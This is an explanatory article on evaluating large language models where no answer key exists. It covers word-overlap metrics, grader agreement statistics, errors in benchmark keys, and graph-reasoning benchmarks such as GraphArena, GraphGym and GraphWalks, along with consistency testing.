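# Evaluating open-ended abilities of large language models without labels: graph understanding, explanation and multi-round dialogue

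## Why open-ended answers lack an answer key

A large language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of writing and replies to text with text. In most tests of these models, as in a school exam, researchers ask questions and compare each reply with an answer they already have. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. A gold label is an answer or grade that the benchmark's makers accept as correct and use to score outputs, and an answer key is a complete set of gold labels. Comparing replies with an answer key works well for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

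Many everyday requests to a language model have no answer key. People ask a model to describe a network of roads or computers, explain an answer, or keep up a conversation through several rounds of questions and corrections. These requests call for open-ended output, a free-form reply that can be acceptable in many different wordings or with different content. Nobody can list all the good replies in advance, and sometimes nobody can say with authority which replies are good, so researchers have to find other evidence of quality.

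### Gold labels and reference answers

A gold label determines whether a reply is correct. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the reply is wrong. A reference answer is one acceptable answer written in advance, and there may be many others, so a reply that differs from it may be worse, just as good, or better. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes reference-based methods as using similarity to the reference as a proxy for quality. This proxy fails when a good reply doesn't resemble the reference.

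Reference-free evaluation means scoring an output without comparing it with a reference answer. The grader, human or machine, works from the request, the conversation so far and perhaps a list of criteria. Ito and colleagues explain that some reference-free measures are statistical models trained to predict human grades, and others were trained on scores from a reference-based measure. Such measures need no reference answer when they run, but they were trained on labels of some kind and can inherit the faults of those labels.

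### A map with six towns

Suppose a map shows six towns, A to F, and six roads: A-B, A-C, B-D, C-D, D-E and E-F. The first four roads form a diamond with A and D at opposite corners, and a single line runs from D through E to F. A user asks a model to list all the shortest routes from A to F, counting each road as one step, and then to explain its answer. Finally, the user says that road B-D has closed and asks the model to revise what it said.

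The list of routes has an answer key. Every trip to F must go through D and then E, and a traveller can get from A to D in two steps, through either B or C. The shortest routes are therefore A-B-D-E-F and A-C-D-E-F, with four roads each. A reply is correct if it lists exactly these two routes, in either order, and incomplete if it lists only one. A program checker, which is code that tests whether an answer meets a task's stated conditions, can mark the reply.

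The explanation has no answer key, although some of its claims can be checked. If the model writes that a road joins B and C, anyone with the map can see that this is false. But a good explanation might start from the bottleneck at D, count outward from A one step at a time, or work backward from F, and it might be two sentences long or ten. It is harder still to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually led the model to its answer. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Checking it against the map can't establish faithfulness, since a model could produce a flawless argument about D that had no part in how it found the routes.

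An answer key can cover only part of the revision. Once B-D closes, A-C-D-E-F is the only shortest route left, so the key can include that route. It can't include the rest of the reply, which depends on what the model wrote earlier. A model that listed both routes should withdraw one. A model that had found only A-C-D-E-F can truthfully say that this route still stands, but it should also admit that its first list was incomplete. No single reply written in advance would fit both conversations, and the number of such branches grows as a conversation gets longer.

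### Four reasons for a missing key

It helps to know why a key is missing, because the remedies differ.

Open-ended questions often lack an answer key because many answers are valid. The same information can be worded in many ways, none necessarily better than the others, and in conversation the content varies too. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* that a limited number of reference answers cannot effectively cover the possible outputs of open-ended tasks. The quality of an answer may still be clear. A competent reader would recognise a good explanation of the two routes on sight, even though no one could write down every good explanation beforehand. An evaluator can then look for properties that every good answer must have.

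Quality may also have several dimensions. One explanation of the routes might be complete but tedious, while another is short and clear but never shows why three roads are too few. A single grade doesn't show how much the grader valued completeness and clarity, and two graders who weigh them differently can rank the explanations differently without either being wrong. Separate scores make the tradeoff visible, but graders still have to decide how much each quality matters.

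In other cases a correct answer exists, but finding it takes a lot of expert time. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and would take experts in adjacent specialties considerably longer. For one problem, a physicist needed about a day just to adapt a calculation from a paper they had co-written. Even a well-staffed project can run short of qualified experts. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to audit six physics benchmarks, but had the staff and expertise to review only 56 of the 70 challenges in one of them, CritPt. Where expert time is the only obstacle, an evaluator can have experts label a sample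 and estimate the rest.

That remedy fails where competent people disagree about what is right. In physics, a fully specified calculation has one result, but whether it was worth doing is a matter of taste, and Chandra and colleagues describe physicists' shared sense of an interesting problem as "far from a consensus". Hiring more graders for a question like that would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not produce an answer key.

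Several of these problems can apply to a single request. The explanation of the road map can be worded in many valid ways and judged on several dimensions of quality, and reasonable people may disagree about how much detail a traveller wants. Expense is hardly a problem here, because the map has only six roads and anyone can check them.

### Scoring by shared words

For years, researchers usually worked around the problem by writing one reference answer and counting how many words an output shared with it. Two such measures became standard, BLEU in machine translation and ROUGE in automatic summarization.

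BLEU measures what share of the runs of consecutive words in the output also occur in the reference. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four words. BLEU combines the shares for each run length by a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE family of measures, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and relates its length to the length of each text.

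Suppose the reference answer for the road map is "the shortest route from A to F uses four roads", and two replies are each ten words long, like the reference.

| Reply | True? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shortest route from A to F uses five roads | No | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| you can get there in four steps but no fewer | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |

The false reply shares nine of its ten words and seven of its nine word pairs with the reference, and the square root of 0.9 × 0.78 is 0.84. The true reply shares only the word "four" and no pairs, so both measures rank the two replies in the wrong order. BLEU was designed for whole collections of text with several references for each item. A second reference worded like the true reply would raise that reply's score, but the false reply would still score 0.84 because it resembles the first reference. More references therefore reduce the number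 of good answers that score too low, but a bad answer that differs from a good one in a single decisive word can still score well.

Dialogue researchers adopted these measures anyway, and *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the scores were meaningful for dialogue. In one example, a speaker suggests going to the cinema. In the recorded conversation, the friend declines and wants to do something active. A model's reply accepts enthusiastically and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

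The main test used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical help sessions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five candidate replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three from different dialogue systems and one from a human writer. Volunteers from a computer science department graded how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these grades with the automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

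On the Twitter conversations, BLEU-2 had the highest correlation with the human grades, at 0.36. ROUGE reached 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. Three other measures compared the meanings of words using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together, and their correlations were between 0.21 and 0.23. On the Ubuntu conversations, no measure had a statistically significant correlation with the human grades. Yet when the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' grades correlated at about 0.95 on both collections, so the volunteers largely agreed on quality, and the automatic scores mostly failed to reflect that agreement.

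Even the 0.36 overstates how well BLEU agrees with human grades. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", which carry little meaning, the correlation fell to 0.20. BLEU also gave clearly lower scores to replies whose length differed from the reference by more than about six words, while people graded them about the same as the others.

The dialogue systems of 2016 were primitive by today's standards, and the test used only 100 replies from each collection, with one reference each. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in narrow applications, where fewer replies are acceptable. But the objection to word counting doesn't depend on how weak the systems were, and it has held up. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, still call overlap measures "far from satisfactory", and much of the field has turned to model graders, which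 are language models that score or compare outputs.

### Validity, reliability and kappa

A score can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or different gradings of the same output agree, and validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it should measure. BLEU is perfectly reliable in the sense that the same two texts always get the same score, but its validity is a problem.

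A measure can give consistent scores without measuring the quality of the answers. On the Ubuntu data, Liu and colleagues found that an embedding measure gave one dialogue system 0.650 and a simpler one 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Yet the measure had no significant correlation with people's judgments of the replies, so the gap doesn't show that the first system's replies were better. Agreement between human graders has the same limitation. Two graders who both favour long explanations of the road map will tend to agree whether or not the explanations are any good.

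Reliability is still worth measuring, because graders who cannot agree with each other cannot all be measuring the same thing. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, however. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 replies, with these results:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 80 | 8 |
| First grader fails | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 replies out of 100. But each of them passes 88, and two people who passed 88% of replies at random, without reading any, would often agree too. Both would pass a given reply with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774, and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014, so the agreement to expect from chance is about 0.789. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

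κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the graders had agreed on 42 passes and 42 failures, with the same 16 disagreements, their agreement would still have been 84%, but the expected chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68.

Statisticians have long argued over whether this behaviour is a flaw. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high observed agreement and a negative kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) finds that the effect becomes evident once one category contains more than about 60% of cases, and that another statistic, AC1, is much steadier. AC1 assumes that chance agreement shrinks as one verdict becomes more dominant, and its value for the 100 replies above is about 0.80.

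So the same table yields 84%, 0.24 or 0.80. Which figure matters depends on what the grades are for. These graders do well at estimating the overall pass rate, since both arrive at 88%, but badly at finding the bad replies, since the second grader fails only 4 of the 12 replies that the first fails. The low kappa of 0.24 reflects that weakness, which the 84% agreement hides. The safest practice is to publish the four counts, from which a reader can work out any of the three figures.

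Averaging over many graders also makes scores more consistent. In the dialogue study, the median kappa between two volunteers was about 0.55, which is moderate agreement, after the researchers had dropped two of the 25 for agreeing too little with the rest. But the average scores from two halves of the group correlated at 0.95, because individual quirks largely cancel when about a dozen people grade the same reply. Kappa and correlation are not on the same scale, but a project with only one grader per reply still gets noisier evidence.

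### When the key is wrong

A task with a gold label might seem free of these worries. But people and programs write the keys, and both make mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues came across this while testing AI agents, which are models with tools such as web search and code execution. They had designed their physics problems to be easy to mark, converting answers into numbers so that no one would have to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. The strongest agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several problems. The researchers went back to the experts who had contributed them, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent's answer matched the corrected solution in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems had left a convention unstated, so more than one answer was defensible, and the researchers widened the key to accept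 the agents' choices.

The researchers properly re-examined solutions that disagreed with an agent's answer, but corrections made this way can only raise a score. They would have had no reason to check a wrong solution that an agent happened to match. The problem grows with ability, because a very strong model's disagreements with the key may well be due to errors in the key, whereas nearly all of a weak model's are its own mistakes.

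In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, experts attributed each of 308 apparent failures to one of three causes. The question or its stored answer was defective in 194 cases, the marking was wrong in 95, and the model had made a genuine error in only 19. Most of these cases came from questions that a leading model had already failed on every attempt, so the proportions don't apply to benchmark questions in general. Some of the marking errors resemble the problems with word overlap. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the scorer compared the form of the expressions and gave the model zero.

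In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test how models apply written rules to particular cases. In one set of tax problems, filers must enter zero on the form if a certain subtraction gives a negative number. The program that generated the answer key skipped this step. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 stored answers, including one that went from a $387 refund to a $703 tax bill. In another benchmark, the key was correct, but the scorer deleted decimal points before reading numbers, so it read a reply of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Fixing this raised the share of accepted replies by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, without any change to the replies or the key.

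Some faults in a benchmark can be found even when no one knows the right answers. Xiao and Cai searched a benchmark of policy violations for records with identical visible contents but opposite labels, and found 60 groups of them in its test set of 11,545 records. A model that always gives the same verdict on the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 labels, however good its judgment is.

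## Graph tasks whose answers a program can check

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some pairs, called edges. The road map is a graph with six nodes and six edges. Its edges run both ways, but a graph of web pages has directed edges, since a page can link to one that doesn't link back. A program can check answers to many questions about a graph with certainty, even when a question has several right answers and nobody has written any of them down.

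### Writing a graph as text

A language model usually receives a graph as text. An edge list names the two ends of every link, so the road map becomes (A, B), (A, C), (B, D), (C, D), (D, E), (E, F). A list of the nodes usually comes first. An adjacency list gives each node's neighbours, so the entry for D would be B, C and E. Both formats contain the same information, but a model may answer better from one than from the other.

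In either format, the shape of the map is no longer visible. In the drawing, it is easy to see that all traffic to F passes through D, but a reader of the edge list has to combine several pairs to work this out, and in a longer list those pairs may be far apart. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a graph with few edges per node takes about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 10 nodes and about 117,000 for 10,000 nodes.

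### Marking an answer without storing it

A program can generate both a question and the information needed to mark the answer. It draws a graph at random, inserts it into a question template and runs an exact algorithm, a procedure that always finds the right answer. For shortest routes, the usual choice is breadth-first search, which works outward from the start one step at a time. From A it reaches B and C after one road, D after two, E after three and F after four. It can also count the shortest routes to each town by adding up the counts for the town's neighbours one step nearer the start. B and C have one each, so D has two, and so do E and F. A complete answer therefore consists of two different routes of four roads each, although the program hasn't stored either route.

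The program applies two tests to a proposed route. The feasibility test checks that the route obeys the rules by starting at A, ending at F and using only roads on the map. The optimality test checks that no feasible route is better, which here means that the route has exactly four roads. Any route that passes both tests is right, even if the programmer never thought of it.

Checking that an answer is optimal can take far more work than checking that it is feasible. A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair has a link, such as researchers who have all written papers with one another. A program can quickly confirm that four named researchers form a clique. But it may have to search a huge number of groups to confirm that no five researchers do, and the known exact methods can become impractically slow as the graph grows. Benchmark makers therefore keep the graphs small for tasks like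 this.

Random generation also supplies new graphs without limit, so a model can't have memorised the answers from its training text. Two early benchmarks from 2023, NLGraph and GPT4Graph, tested models on small graphs. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists the graphs in NLGraph as having 5 to 35 nodes and those in GPT4Graph as having 10 to 20. The NLGraph paper concluded that language models had some initial ability to reason about graphs, while the GPT4Graph paper found that the models it tested fell short of a thorough understanding.

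### Comprehension and correctness

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Graphs*, Liu and Wu (2023) tried to separate several things that understanding a graph might mean. They generated 50 random graphs with 20 to 50 nodes and 50 to 500 edges, and gave them as edge lists to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and two open models, Wizard-Vicuna-13B and 30B-Lazarus. The tasks included finding a path between two nodes, counting a node's edges, finding a triangle, and saying whether one node was one, two or three steps from another.

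Liu and Wu used four measures. Comprehension was the share of replies that were relevant and logical, whether or not they were correct. Correctness was the share of right answers. Fidelity was how far a user could trust a list of answers, which depended on how many wrong answers came with the right ones. Rectification was a model's ability to remove its mistakes on a second look while keeping what was right.

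On path finding, comprehension and correctness came far apart:

| Model | Comprehension | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% | 50% |
| Wizard-Vicuna-13B | 78% | 4% |
| 30B-Lazarus | 66% | 4% |

The comprehension measure can't establish that GPT-4 understood all 50 graphs in the top row and only made mistakes in solving 14 of them. Suppose a model describes breadth-first search and then gives the route A-B-C-D-E-F. The reply would probably count as comprehension because it is on topic and coherent. It would also count if the map had different roads, because the grader doesn't check which roads exist. A stricter grader might require each step to follow from the edge list, but it would then fail any wrong path, and GPT-4's 14 wrong answers all passed.

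The measure is better described as a test of whether the reply makes sense as a reply. This is useful to know about a weak model, and the two open models sometimes produced meaningless strings of characters, but it has little validity as a measure of understanding a graph. A better test would use simple questions whose answers depend on the particular graph, such as Liu and Wu's task of counting the edges at a given node. GPT-4 got 42% of these right and GPT-3.5-turbo 22%. A model can fail this task because it loses count, so a wrong total doesn't prove that it misread the graph, but scores this low are hard to reconcile with complete comprehension.

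Some of the high correctness scores are also less impressive than they look. When the question was whether one node was two steps from another, the correct answer was yes in 87.2% of cases. Always answering yes would therefore have beaten GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 80.8%, and nearly matched GPT-4, which scored 88.4%. Asking for a path is a stronger test because a guessed path is seldom valid.

Liu and Wu also tried adding "Let's think step by step" or a worked example to the prompt. GPT-4's path-finding score fell from 72% to 68% with the instruction and rose to 76% with the example. Each change amounts to two answers out of 50, too few to show that either prompt helped or hurt. The example mattered more on other tasks. For the two-step question, replacing an example whose answer was yes with one whose answer was no lowered GPT-4's score from 91.2% to 73.2% and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's from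 66.0% to 85.2%.

### Right answers mixed with wrong ones

Many requests call for a list, and a list can be partly right. Suppose a model answers the question about the road map with three routes:

| Route | Do all the roads exist? | Roads used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-D-E-F | Yes | 4 | Right |
| A-C-D-E-F | Yes | 4 | Right |
| A-B-C-D-E-F | No, B-C is missing | 5 | Wrong |

The last route would be wrong even if there were a road from B to C, because it would still be one road too long. The reply therefore fails if the list must be exactly right, but passes if it only has to include a right answer. The choice of rule can change a score a great deal. In one of Liu and Wu's tasks, 26% of 30B-Lazarus's replies contained at least one right answer, but only 8% were entirely right.

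Two proportions describe a mixed list more fully. Precision is the share of the listed answers that are right, here two out of three. Recall is the share of the right answers that appear in the list, here two out of two. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.80

Even with a score of 0.80, a traveller who picks one of the three routes at random has a one in three chance of choosing one that uses a nonexistent road. High recall may matter more to someone who will check each route against the map anyway.

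Liu and Wu asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to list all the shortest paths between two nodes in each graph. GPT-3.5-turbo listed 107 right paths and 810 wrong ones, and GPT-4 listed 124 right and 121 wrong. Judging by the percentages Liu and Wu report, there were about 434 shortest paths in all, so both models missed most of them and differed mainly in how many wrong paths they listed.

A reader can spot some of these errors without seeing the graph. In a reply that Liu and Wu present as typical, the model names breadth-first search as its method and then lists paths from node 8 to node 22. The first has three steps, the second four and the last sixteen, so they can't all be shortest paths. Two are identical and stop at node 20.

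Errors also increased with graph size. In a separate test on graphs with 35 nodes, GPT-3.5-turbo listed 35 correct paths and 2,668 wrong ones, while GPT-4 listed 18 correct and 197 wrong. Counting only the correct paths would rank GPT-3.5-turbo above GPT-4.

To measure rectification, Liu and Wu gave a model the list from the main test and asked it to remove the incorrect paths. The table adds precision, recall and F1, worked out from their counts:

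| Paths listed by | Checked by | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Not checked | 107 | 810 | 12% | 25% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | 107 | 806 | 12% | 25% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | 83 | 144 | 37% | 19% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | Not checked | 124 | 121 | 51% | 29% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 93 | 48 | 66% | 21% | 0.32 |

GPT-3.5-turbo removed only four of its own 810 wrong paths. GPT-4 removed 82% of those 810 and 60% of its own wrong paths, but each time it also removed about 26% of the correct ones. It added five paths across the two reviews, all correct. Reviewing its own list raised GPT-4's precision but lowered its recall, and its F1 score fell.

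Liu and Wu interpret a model's failure to remove errors as a sign of high confidence, but a model that can't tell right paths from wrong ones might also leave the list unchanged. Asking a model to remove errors also implies that there are some, which may encourage it to delete correct answers. A list with no errors would have been a useful control.

### GraphArena's four outcomes

When a model answers a graph problem with a path, a program can check every step for mistakes. Many benchmarks ask only for a number or a yes or no, which gives much less evidence of where a model went wrong. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires models to give the path or group of nodes behind each answer. Its 10,000 problems are built from pieces of real networks, including airline routes, friendships and co-authorship, because random graphs may not resemble the ones people ask about.

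The marking program first tries to extract the proposed solution from the reply. If it can't, the outcome is missing. It then tests feasibility, and an answer that breaks the rules is hallucinatory. Finally, it compares a feasible answer with the best possible one, found by an exact algorithm, and labels it correct or suboptimal. For the shortest route from A to B on the road map, the outcomes would be:

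| Route given | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | Correct | No route is shorter |
| A-C-D-B | Suboptimal | The roads exist, but one road would do instead of three |
| A-D-B | Hallucinatory | No road joins A and D |
| None that the program can extract | Missing | There is nothing to test |

A model asked how many roads the shortest route from A to F uses might answer four and give the route A-B-C-E-F. The number is right, but the route is impossible because the map has no road from B to C or from C to E. A scorer that checks only the number would still give full marks. Tang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which models had to find the largest clique in a network of co-authors. DeepSeek-V2 correctly found a clique of four. GPT-4o found a valid clique of three, which was not the largest. Llama3-8b named four authors, which was the right number, but they did not form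 a clique.

Separating the outcomes also shows how a model falls short. On the larger graphs for the hardest kind of task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best possible answer 7.2% of the time but a feasible one 51.9% of the time. A delivery company might accept a route slightly longer than the best, but it couldn't use a route that doesn't exist. Missing answers were below 1% in most settings, but they made up more than a third of Qwen2.5-72b's replies on the same tasks. Those replies are weak evidence about graph reasoning, since the fault may lie in the format or the extraction. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the marking method doesn't depend on the model.

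### Mistakes in the solver

The optimality test is reliable only if the program that finds the best answer is correct. Programmers can use well-tested code for breadth-first search, but new tasks need new solvers. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the solvers for GraphGym, their benchmark of 202 graph tasks. People then wrote test cases for each solver and sent failures back to the model for correction. About 80% of the model-written solvers were correct, and errors in the other 20% would have made the benchmark less reliable.

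A faulty solver can do more damage than a mistake in a single stored answer, because the benchmark may use the solver to label every graph for that task. Test cases reduce this risk, but a solver may pass them all and still fail on an unusual graph. Feasibility tests can expose some of these errors. If a solver reported that the shortest route from A to F had five roads, a model's valid route with four would prove the solver wrong. The tests can't do this when the benchmark asks only for a number.

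### Answering in text or writing code

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on GraphArena, built GrAlgoBench, a harder benchmark with nine tasks and 2,700 graphs of up to 160 nodes. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, and most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. Eight of the nine tasks require only a number, so some answers marked correct may come from impossible solutions, as in GraphArena's clique example.

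Problems on larger graphs are harder and also take more text to describe. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened the node names, which increased the description from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at finding the heaviest triangle fell from 100% to 22%. Since the graph problem was no harder, the longer text must account for the drop.

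Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they let three models write and run code. On graphs with 121 to 160 nodes, GPT-5-mini solved every minimum spanning tree problem with code, after failing all of them without it. These problems ask for the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. Across the three tasks in this comparison, theFmodels' majority answers over repeated attempts were right 84% to 100% of the time when they used code.

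Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast with a single small model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*. In their method, the model rewrites the problem without the graph data, designs an algorithm, and then turns it into code. A separate script extracts the graph from the text.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini answering in text | GPT-4o-mini designing and running code |
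|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 41.4% | 99.3% |
| GraphArena | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| GraphInstruct | 59.9% | 99.9% |
| GraphWiz | 51.6% | 92.7% |
| Talk like a Graph | 61.3% | 99.9% |

Zhang and colleagues exclude code from their main test of reasoning because, in their view, it does the hardest parts for the model: remembering the graph and carrying out the steps. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the reasoning lies in choosing or designing an algorithm, and that making a model imitate hundreds of repetitive steps in prose underestimates its ability. A test that allows code is enough for a user who just wants a correct route, but studying whether a model can keep track of a structure described in a long document requires the test without code.

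Code can also make a benchmark too easy, because software libraries contain routines for many classic graph problems and a model may only have to recognise which one to call. Hu and colleagues therefore collected 239 problems from programming contests, most of which need a new or adapted algorithm. Their method still outperformed the others, but its average accuracy was only 33.7%.

GraphGym helps to show where code makes the difference. Wang and colleagues compared answers in text, code with the graph in the prompt, and code that reads the graph from a file. These are average percentages of exactly correct answers:

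| Method | 10 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Code, graph in prompt | 77.9 | 52.3 | 23.1 | 14.2 |
| Code, graph in file | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 46.3 |

At 1,000 nodes, code helps little if the model still has to extract the graph from the prompt. When the graph is in a file, the program reads it, and accuracy stays above 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining decline at 10,000 nodes to programs running out of time or memory. A wrong answer on a large graph may therefore come from misreading the edges, choosing a bad method or exceeding a computing limit, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these causes.

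### GraphWalks and newer models

Most of the models in GraphGym had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. These models are small by current standards, so their scores don't show the limit of what AI can do with a graph in text. The best evidence on stronger models comes from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025. It fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, with a directed graph whose nodes have meaningless strings of letters and digits for names. The model must find either the nodes a given number of steps from a starting point or a node's parents, which are the nodes with an edge pointing to it.

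Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives these F1 scores for Mythos 5, averaged over five trials:

| Task | 256,000-token set | 1-million-token set |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes a given number of steps away | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Parents of a node | 99.96% | 97.5% |

In the shorter version of the parents task, four of the five runs missed one node in the same problem, and the fifth made no mistakes. Following edges for several steps was harder, and performance fell as length increased, but the decline began at far greater lengths than the one Zhang and colleagues found in 2026. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Partly correct lists earn partial credit, so an F1 score of 91.1% doesn't mean that the model solved 91.1% of the problems.

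Anthropic fixed two problems in this simple test. The published scoring rule gave zero to a model that correctly returned an empty list, and Anthropic changed the score to full marks. An empty list would be correct if all the roads on the map were one-way and led away from A, because A would have no parents. Anthropic also reworded the prompt to ask for nodes at exactly a given distance, because a reader could take the original to mean any node up to that distance. On the road map, only D is exactly two roads from A, while B, C and D are all within two. A model that reasonably listed all three would get an F1 score of 0.50 if the key contained only D.

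Laboratories may be ceasing to report GraphWalks results. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists only ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs software. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives long-context results only for MRCR, a test of retrieving items from long text. Both companies have released stronger models since June, so Mythos 5's scores are best taken as a minimum for what AI can now do on this kind of task.

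### When every statement is true

If a task has a definite answer, a program can keep marking it however strong the models become. A program can also verify a description of a graph, but it can't decide which of two accurate descriptions is more useful without being told what the reader wants. For example, one description of the map might give the number of towns and roads, six of each, and then list every road. Another might state that A and D are connected in two ways, but that everyone going to E or F has to pass through D. A program can verify both, and can confirm the bottleneck by deleting D and testing whether a route from A to F remains. Someone copying the map needs the full list, while someone planning road repairs probably needs to hear about D.

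The same difficulty arises earlier, when someone turns a real situation into a graph. If every road counts as one step, the routes to F through B and C are equally short, but a driver will prefer B if the road through C climbs a mountain. A route that the checker correctly accepts for the graph may therefore be poor advice for the driver. Some GraphGym questions describe the graph through an everyday story, and models scored only about two to four percentage points lower on these than on the explicit versions. But the benchmark had already fixed which graph the model should find in each story. A person asking for help with a real journey may not have decided what matters, and two sensible readers could draw different graphs from the same request.

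GraphGym marks answers automatically, but selecting its questions still required judgment. Wang and colleagues used a model to score each task from 1 to 5 for clarity, naturalness, suitability as a graph problem and whether it had a unique answer, and discarded any task that scored below 3 on any criterion. Two people with expertise in graph algorithms also scored a sample of 20 tasks. The model's agreement with them was high, with weighted kappas (which penalise large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.89 and 0.88. This is encouraging, but 20 tasks provide limited evidence. The result also concerns whether a question is well written, which is easier to agree on than whether an interpretation of a graph is worth having.

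## Testing whether answers stay the same when they should

A consistency test checks whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, so it can be used even when a program has no way to tell a right route from a wrong one. Suppose a model answers that the shortest route from A to F uses four roads, but answers five when given the same map with the roads listed in a different order. The map hasn't changed, so at least one answer is wrong, although the mismatch doesn't show which.

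Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and gives squaring as an example. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that gives different squares for 7 and -7 has a fault. One such rule can generate any number of tests. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 rules to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

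The test works whenever the questions fix a relation between the answers, even if the answers needn't be equal. Closing a road can never make the shortest route shorter, so a model has made a mistake if it says the route uses four roads before a closure and three afterwards. Comparing more answers can reveal more errors. If ten versions of a question must have the same answer, and a model gives the answer 4 for seven of them and 5 for the other three, at least three answers are wrong, and seven are wrong if the true answer is 5.

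### Three tests on the road map

A tester can rename the towns, so that A to F become M, T, K, R, H and C, and ask for the distance from M to C. The correct answer is still four. The original names happen to give a hint, because towns later in the alphabet are never closer to A than earlier ones. A model that relied on this pattern could do well on the original map and fail on the renamed one.

The tester can also shuffle the list of roads, or ask for the distance from F to A instead of from A to F. Neither change affects the correct answer, because the order of the list carries no information and the roads run both ways. The reverse-distance test would be invalid on a map with one-way streets.

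All three tests must compare something that the map determines. If a model names A-B-D-E-F the first time and A-C-D-E-F the second, both routes are right, and a test that required identical routes would wrongly report an error. The tester can safely compare the length of the route, or the complete list of shortest routes after translating the names back and allowing for direction.

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, ran tests of this kind on 49 graph tasks, with 100 graphs for each. Their six models included two versions of G1, which other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on graph problems. Renaming the nodes changed G1's accuracy more than Qwen's. One task involved pairing nodes from two groups, and in the original benchmark the lowest-numbered nodes always formed one of the groups. A model could learn this pattern in training and use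 it to score higher on that benchmark. Accuracy fell when random renaming broke the pattern.

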